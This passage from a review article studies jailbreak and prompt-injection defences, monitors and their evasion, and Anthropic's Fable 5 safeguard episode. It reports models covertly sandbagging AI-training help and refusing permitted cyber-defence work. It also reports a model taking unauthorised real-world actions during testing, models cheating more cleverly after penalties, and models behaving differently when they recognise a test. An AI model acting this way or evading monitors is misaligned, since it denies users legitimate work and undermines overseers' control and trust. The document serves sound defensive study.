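Published lists of attacks are also unusually easy to defend against, because developers have been able to train on them. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Many researchers also run a general-purpose automated attack, but usually without adjusting it to the defence or giving it much computation. Strong automated attacks are slow. One well-known method queries the model about 256,000 times to produce a single short piece of text.

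Real attackers can't try everything in *A* either, so an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on the true rate. A defence may survive such a test because the attacker was weak, though a single break is enough to prove that it can fail.

Researchers had already seen this with image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Attackers could also fool a classifier and the detector protecting it at the same time. For images, a short program that needs little compute breaks most defences more reliably than a person can. Nobody has an equally reliable program for text, so Nasr and colleagues think testing language models is more like ordinary computer security, where skilled people find most of the weaknesses.

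### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had claimed attack success rates near zero.

The twelve defences fall into four groups. The first adds instructions to the prompt, for example to mark which text the model should trust. The second trains the model on attacks. The third uses a separate detector to screen the text, and the fourth relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a hidden test phrase. The researchers attacked all twelve with automated searches and also ran a public competition to attack some of them.

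| Group | Defence | Problem | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | above 95% |
| | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI | Prompt injection | above 90% |
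| | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Prompt injection | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Hidden information | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| | MELON | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

The results against static attacks had been very different. The benchmark's fixed attacks had a published success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, and succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. In the original study of circuit breakers, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B was 3.8%.

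Nasr and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. They tested each defence mostly the way its developers had, so the tasks and the definitions of success differ from row to row. They also chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defence. PIGuard's 71% may mean that it is the most robust of the four detectors, or only that the search was a poorer match for it.

The percentages also don't show how hard each defence was to break. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power and wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all. Their automated attacker also received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide.

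More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every challenge. They had less information than the automated attacker and did not know which defence, if any, they were facing. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%, counting a challenge as beaten if any one contestant beat it. This collective figure is still the relevant one for a developer whose product is open to the public, since one person can find an attack and share it.

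### The claim about training

The trained defences did no better than the others. Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers. They say only training that searches for new attacks inside the training loop has made those classifiers meaningfully robust, and they claim this only for the kinds of attack used in the search.

Their study doesn't test the claim on language models, because they class all three trained defences as training against existing attacks. Their results show that such training fails, but not how well the alternative would work.

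Searching for attacks during training probably helps language models too, but nobody has shown that it is necessary or sufficient for robustness. Data Sentinel's detector failed even though it was fine-tuned with a min-max objective, which includes such a search. Activation consistency training involves no adversarial search, yet it almost completely stopped Shah and colleagues' jailbreak attacker on three of five models, although that attacker had learned from examples much like the training data.

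### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

The best evidence for monitors comes from Anthropic's tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of text classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. For the first test, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that worked on all ten. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying.

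Participants submitted 113 reports. No strategy got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine reports contained answers to more than six in that much detail. When the researchers required the full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got more than six across all their reports combined. The most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so the scores probably overstate how useful the answers were.

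Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate what this would mean for someone trying to make a weapon. Suppose the project takes *N* steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all is 0.6 to the power *N*, which is about 0.6% for ten steps. They present the model as an illustration. A strategy that works at one step is likely to work at similar ones, so the real protection would be weaker.

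The prototype also refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable, so the test says little about a monitor that a company could deploy.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a second test to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations. All of them got past the first question, but nobody got past the eighth in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their strategies a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

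Participants in the public test had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real service it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them.

### Whether the two results conflict

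Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, while the first group of testers spent thousands of hours on Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as a break. Nasr and colleagues counted individual successes, and Anthropic's classifiers also failed by that standard. In the first test, four reports contained answers to the hardest of the ten questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and more than 30 contained such answers to the easiest.

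The right measure depends on the harm. A prompt injection that makes a model email a private document to a stranger does its damage the first time it succeeds. Someone planning a chemical weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so a monitor that forces the attacker to start again at each question is useful even though some attacks get past it.

The monitors were also very different. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke were small classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and the fourth was a proprietary Google product. Anthropic fine-tuned its prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a full-sized chat model, and found that larger classifiers were more robust. Anthropic's testers had a description of the system but did not see confidence scores.

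The tasks probably matter too. A detailed recipe for a nerve agent looks dangerous in any context, so an output classifier can stop it however the user got the model to write it. But many successful prompt injections look like ordinary office text, and Nasr and colleagues say that detectors could not flag them without raising many more false alarms.

The two results are therefore compatible. A determined attacker can beat either kind of monitor on a single request, but a large monitor with a narrow job can make a broad, repeatable break take a lot of effort. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports the same pattern from tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Every leading model could be jailbroken, but for some models the time this took rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes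 for other harmful content. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits the improvement to engineering effort.

Hours of human work may be the wrong way to measure a defence's strength if attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers. Because the attack sets off many flags during development, they concluded that checks on single exchanges need support from monitoring across many queries.

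### Detectors that read activations

Attackers have also evaded detectors that use a model's activations. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) reduced the share of attacks caught by harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. JBShield, another detector, had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) raised the attack success rate against it to as much as 53.4%, then built a replacement that limited their best attack to a 7% success rate.

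The second half of that result calls for some caution, because the people who attacked the replacement had also designed it. Both attacks relied on the model's weights, so they are a more immediate threat to models that anyone can download than to a probe inside a hosted service.

### Filtering for a known secret

One defence in the 2026 studies never failed against an adaptive attacker. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's developer instructions and had another language model try to extract them. The attacker acted as the chatbot's user, which NIST also counts as prompt injection. The researchers tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. Both chatbot and attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off.

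The defence that held was an output filter, a few lines of ordinary program code that block any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. The filter alone and a combination of all the defences each went through three runs of 5,000 attacks without a leak. (The paper gives a total of 15,000 attacks, which is probably the figure for each configuration.)

The other single defences all failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. The table shows when the attacker first extracted nearly everything.

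| Defence | Round |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules telling the model to keep the secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the rules at the start and end | 277 |

Short tests would have missed most of this. After 25 rounds, the defence that repeated the rules had leaked in only 0.4% of attacks, and none of those leaks was serious. Attacks on the failed defences typically achieved almost nothing for a long time, then suddenly obtained nearly everything, so a low rate early in a test did not show that the defence would last.

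The perfect record shows only that the filter worked as designed, because the scoring used the same kind of text matching as the filter. A reply counted as a leak only if it contained the secrets or other hidden text word for word, and the filter blocks such replies. The test can't show whether the attacker ever obtained a secret in altered form, and the researchers acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring would miss such a leak.

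Deep and colleagues conclude that a model can't be trusted to protect itself, but one of their results suggests a milder conclusion. When they removed the filter from the combination of all defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, with a worst score of 0.10. Each secret counted for 0.30, so the remaining defences had protected all three secrets, at least in their exact form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

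An output filter of this kind suits narrow tasks, where the developer can list exactly what must never appear. Nobody can write such a list for bomb-making instructions, because a model can word them in endless ways. Where a list is possible, the filter takes almost no computation and blocks everything on the list however the prompt is worded, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Agents that browse the web

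Web agents are models that click, type and download files on a user's behalf. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for two kinds of agent, one that sees only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. An agent counted as compromised if it completed the attacker's goal, such as typing login details into a fake page, before the defence raised an alarm. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten tries per page.

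Adaptive attacks compromised defended agents about 92% of the time on average, both those with page information and those with screenshots only. The researchers' fixed attacks had averaged 81% against defended agents with page information and 78% against those with screenshots only, so adaptation added 11 to 14 percentage points. Most of the defences did almost nothing against the fixed attacks, which compromised undefended agents 89% to 92% of the time.

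Adapting the attacks mattered most against the few defences that had been working. SnapGuard looks for suspicious features in screenshots, DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task, and the third adds examples of cautious behaviour to the agent's instructions.

| Defence | Page information: fixed | Page information: adaptive | Screenshots only: fixed | Screenshots only: adaptive |
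|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples in the instructions | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Several of the defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in an older benchmark. The researchers' new attacks beat most of these defences even before being adapted to them, which suggests that the defences had learned to recognise little beyond the older attacks. A developer who tests against an old benchmark can therefore get a badly misleading result, even if real attackers never study the defence.

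Some of the protection also came with many false alarms. DeAction interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs for agents with page information, but only 5 of 60 for agents with screenshots. The researchers also retrained one of the detectors, WARD, on their own attack pages. This cut the compromise rate from around 90% to zero, but the share of harmless pop-ups that set off an alarm rose from 1.1% to 39% for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. The zero rate was measured on fixed pages of the kind used in the retraining, and the results include no new adaptive attacks on the retrained detector.

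All the main results are for one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The attacks transferred to two other open models, with average compromise rates between 84% and 95%, but larger commercial agents might be harder to compromise.

### Three Claude models

The rates are much lower for the strongest commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) reported automated jailbreaks of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests, from fraud to malware. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified it as harmful.

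The first three rows of the table give success rates for three kinds of attack. The fourth row gives the share of attempts of the second and third kinds combined that drew any reply, and the last two rows give success rates for only the attempts that drew one.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One new rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
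| Repeated search guided by the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Rewording, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Guided search succeeded 50 times as often as the fixed templates against Opus 4.8, and more than 100 times as often against Fable 5. A developer who tested only the templates, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, would have concluded that jailbreaks were almost solved.

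The middle kind of attack is not adaptive, since it makes one attempt and does not use the result. On Fable 5.1, it still worked almost as well as guided search. As with the web agents, an attack with new wording may not need to adapt to the defence.

Fable 5.1 was also the newest of the three models and the least robust overall, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade preserves the previous version's protection. The size of the decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 becomes the least robust if one or two of the five judges are enough to confirm a jailbreak. Fable 5 was the most robust under every judging rule. Its combined jailbreak rate for rewording and search on cybersecurity was 0.28%, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8, but it was the worst of the three on misinformation.

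These rates are far below the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues reached, but they come from much less effort per request. The search went only three steps deep, and more than half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step. Franco notes that the panel saw only the answers that an initial automatic check flagged, so the figures leave out any harmful answers the check missed. The attacks still produced 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and more than 1,200 from each of the other two models.

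Fable 5's advantage against guided search nearly disappears when empty replies are excluded. Franco interprets an empty reply as the model declining to engage. But a model that refuses usually writes a refusal, so some of the empty replies may have come from a filter on the service. If so, part of what looks like the model's own robustness came from a monitor, and an outside tester cannot separate the two. Franco did not try to reproduce the output filters and monitoring used in finished products, and expects that they would lower the attack success rates further.

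## What deployed systems have shown

Deployed systems run their defences on millions of ordinary requests, so their records show how much the defences inconvenience honest users and how quickly developers can repair them under pressure. Test sets are a poor guide to both. Cunningham and colleagues needed live conversations to learn that their probe cascade would refuse 0.05% of real traffic.

Deployment records are weak evidence of how many attacks a defence stops. A monitor's log lists only the attacks the monitor flagged, and developers rarely run the same model without the defence for comparison. Anthropic came close in June 2026, when it released one model in two versions, but only selected partners got the less guarded version. Any difference in how often people misused the two versions would therefore mostly reflect differences between their users.

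A monitor's logs can be missing. Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the lack of alarms on those platforms during those 11 months does not show that nobody misused the model, and anyone looking for misuse later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

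### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the best-documented repair of a deployed defence, which began with a dispute over whether the defence had failed. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, safety training and later review of usage. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

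The safeguards were strict enough to annoy people immediately. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the service switched to a weaker model. Fable 5 was also designed to give worse answers, without disclosing it, to people who wanted help training advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic began openly sending those requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and soon afterwards it fixed the response to the protein question.

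Claims that Fable 5 had been jailbroken appeared quickly. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on sensitive topics, but an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Researchers at Amazon had meanwhile found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

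After learning of the Amazon report, the US government issued an export-control directive on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

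Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

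Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but does not say how many attempts that figure is based on. Because the figure covers only one known technique, it is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop attackers who change their approach. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong.

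The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic has not published how many more. When it flags a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, so a user with a harmless request gets a weaker answer rather than none. But Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so blocking Fable 5 may do little to hinder an attacker on this task.

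### What the critics dispute

Many security specialists thought the government had misread the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed a copy and described the behaviour as ordinary defensive work, in which a model finds a bug, fixes it and tests the fix. She said that Anthropic had given her the report but was not paying her (*The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison, 2026).

Dozens of specialists signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". They argued that other commercial and open models could do the same things, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The government reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too.

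The published evidence supports the critics on the Amazon technique, since much weaker models reproduced the technique's results, but it cannot show whether someone could have found a more dangerous one. Anthropic counted 1,000 hours of testing before launch without a universal jailbreak, but Franco later used automated attacks to extract hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5, few of them about cybersecurity. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

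The letter's signatories also complained that Fable 5's safeguards were already oversensitive, and that security workers could not get help with basic defensive tasks on launch day. If they are also right about the Amazon report, the fix made the model less useful to defenders while preventing little harm. A figure like 99% does not resolve this objection, because it counts blocked requests whether or not they needed blocking.

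### The safety margin

Anthropic had expected many of these complaints. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. In a follow-up post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
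| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow, though some false alarms occur |

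An invented example shows how the margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.2. A request to develop an exploit that normally scores 0.7 would then score 0.5. A classifier that blocks everything above 0.6 would let it through, but one that blocks everything above 0.3 would still stop it.

The jailbreak would work on a low-risk request that normally scores 0.4 by lowering its score to 0.2, but the attacker would gain almost nothing. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category. The burden falls on every honest user whose request scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

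The boundary between the classes also changes over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while allowing it to find the rest. A high-risk vulnerability may therefore become low-risk when a competitor releases a model that can also find it. The developer then has to update the classifier even if nobody has attacked it.

### Grading a jailbreak

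Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the bypass was. An attack success rate does not help, since it counts a recipe for ransomware and a routine bug report equally. Anthropic's post therefore included a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

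- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced a severe vulnerability in common software, if it could combine with another jailbreak, or if the developer has no quick way to fix it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

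Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have rated highly, but the same result today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect it.

On this scale, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0 or slightly above, because many models could reproduce it. But the draft came out after the suspension, and Anthropic, which wrote it, had an obvious interest in how people would judge that case. A scale agreed on by several developers would be more credible.

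The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published such a proposal in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the proposal uses much the same four measures and scores each from zero to three. Capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the system before then.

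### How fast each defence can be repaired

If no defence is perfect, the time between discovering an attack and blocking it matters a great deal. Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 ready within 18 days of the directive. That period also included reviewing the Amazon report and working with the government, so the training itself may have taken much less time. Eighteen days is still a useful upper limit on the time needed for an urgent repair to one monitor.

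An older experiment shows that such a repair can need very little data. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues gave defenders a few examples of each new jailbreaking strategy and had a language model generate many similar attacks. The best method fine-tuned an input classifier on the generated attacks. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on similar jailbreaks and more than 15 on jailbreaks that differed from the examples. The tests were static, so they show that a monitor can learn to block a new attack quickly, but not how long attackers would need to find another.

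A probe should be even faster to retrain. It has far fewer weights than a language model, and McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe considerably with 32 labelled examples. Training is probably the quickest part of the job. The developer still has to collect examples of the attack, choose a threshold and check for false alarms on ordinary traffic, which takes about as long for a probe as for a text classifier. The Fable 5 repair suggests that false alarms can be the harder problem.

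Retraining the guarded model can also take little data. Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests for each model. But the new weights affect everything the model does, so the developer has to retest its general abilities and its refusals. The developer also has to check any probe attached to the model, since Duan found that fine-tuning substantially harmed probes in about half of the tests. Retraining cannot repair copies of the old weights that people have already downloaded.

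These differences make a monitor the natural place for an emergency repair, with changes to the model left for the next planned release. The Fable 5 case supports repairing the monitor in an emergency, but it does not show how long the alternatives would have taken, because Anthropic repaired only the classifier.

Attackers are getting faster too. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with people competing for rewards between April and September 2026. Both tried the same eight questions against the same three generations of production classifiers. The automated system beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes ran for weeks to months.

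An 18-day repair is slow when an automated search takes two days, even though it is quick compared with a human search that lasts months. Developers can use the same automation before release to find weaknesses first. They can also monitor across many exchanges for the failed attempts that such a search produces.

### Asking the model to review the conversation

Anthropic has used a monitor of this kind since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

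The method resembles a text classifier in that its assessment is text, and a probe in that it can reuse results stored when Claude processed the conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that the method adds less than 2% to the computation.

Anthropic first trained Claude for this task to imitate example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had read the full safety rules. The loss covered only the assessment, so Claude did not learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments that had the right format, identified violations and their categories correctly, recognised refusals and gave priorities close to those from Mythos Preview.

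On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, self-assessment would catch 62% of all harmful conversations (0.78 × 0.80), plus an unknown share of those the stronger classifier missed.

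Agreement with the stronger classifier can also understate how accurate self-assessment is, because a harmful conversation that self-assessment correctly flags but the classifier misses is counted as a false positive. The comparison cannot reveal harmful conversations that both monitors miss.

凤凰网 also reports that detection at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest. Detection barely fell when the developers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. A capable model can apply what it already knows about fraud, whereas a probe can usually recognise only the kinds of harm in its training data.

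### Why the same monitor is poor at blocking

Self-assessment works much less well as a live filter. When Anthropic tested it for blocking attacks, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Attackers learn immediately which attempts were blocked, so they can keep adjusting until one works. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, without telling users what it flags, and leaves blocking to its other classifiers.

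Background review also makes a 1% false positive rate more tolerable. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, only about 7% of the flags would be correct, so a single flag would not justify suspending an account. But Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several urgent flags.

Grouping helps because a single account should rarely get many false alarms. If an account has 50 harmless conversations, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of five or more flags is about 1 in 7,000. An account with 25 harmful conversations would get about 20 flags at the reported detection rate.

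The method has found misuse that Anthropic's other tools missed. In one case, a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the company used the flags to find a group automating investment scams with Claude. These cases are better evidence of the method's value than the 78% figure because they do not depend on another classifier's output, but they do not show how much misuse remains undetected. Anthropic expects to miss some users who deliberately try to evade its safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

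The calculation for grouped flags also assumes that false alarms are independent, which is least true for people whose honest work looks dangerous. A security analyst who asks about malware all day may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, and their account could easily look worse than an attacker's with one harmful question.

### Refusing the people who defend networks

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to help people defending computer systems. They tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work.

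The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate varied far more between tasks:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But they seem to have refused requests that broadly resembled harmful ones, not just those containing certain keywords. A numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.827, while the presence of suspicious words and claims of permission gave only 0.572. As Scale Labs, the company's research arm, points out, a single message rarely shows whether its author is attacking or defending.

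Defenders who said they had permission were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6%). Removing the claim lowered the rate to 13.7%, although asking again might account for some of that drop. Attackers often claim to have permission, so a model trained to resist jailbreaks may learn to treat the claim as a warning sign.

The true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than reported. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. When three of them checked 200 responses by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the automatic search had found 50%. They therefore describe their rates as upper bounds.

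These refusals came from the models' own training, so the study is evidence of a drawback of training rather than of monitors. The study is also old. Anthropic's current rules for Fable 5 class defensive configuration, incident response and reverse engineering of malware as benign, so its classifiers should allow them. The complaints on launch day suggest that the problem persists in some form, but nobody has repeated the measurement on Fable 5.

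A refusal hurts a defender more than an attacker who has other options. Cisco Talos, a security company's research group, argues that attackers can choose a less restricted model, such as China's GLM-5.2, while many defenders depend on commercial services and lose time with every refusal. This argument is strongest for tasks that open models already do well. When the guarded model is much more capable than any model an attacker can download, its refusals still deny the attacker useful help.

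Anthropic plans to give known defenders more access. Verifying users would let a monitor apply different thresholds to them, so a hospital's security team could do work that an anonymous account could not. The model's own refusals are harder to adjust for each user because everyone gets the same weights. Another reason is that in Campbell and colleagues' tests, the models treated a user's claim to be a defender as a reason for suspicion.

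## Harmful behaviour that no attacker asked for

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and, without being asked to, took actions that affected real people and organisations.

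Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three other incidents that Anthropic reported in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes all these incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in its documentation for earlier models but had not managed to train them out.

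### Why the ranking may change

Every successful jailbreak gives a developer an example of failure to train on. But a model's own harmful tendencies may appear only in long tasks or unusual situations, so the developer may have no example of them until the harm has happened. Min-max adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail, but it can find only the kinds of failure that its loss measures.

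Training on the examples that do turn up may also teach a model to hide its bad behaviour. Suppose a developer catches a model lying about its work and penalises the lies. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by lying only when the grader is unlikely to notice, and both changes earn the same score in training. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks this is already a problem. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

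Failing examples are harder to collect when models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic inspected the activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural tests and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic barely estimates how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

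Models that reason about how a test works could behave better or worse in the test than in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason this way. They respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although most people would expect the opposite.

A monitor can prevent harm without changing the model's tendencies. When there is no hostile input to detect, however, it has to detect the failure from the model's output, actions or activations, and the monitor's training data may not include that kind of failure.

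### Monitors tested on unforeseen failures

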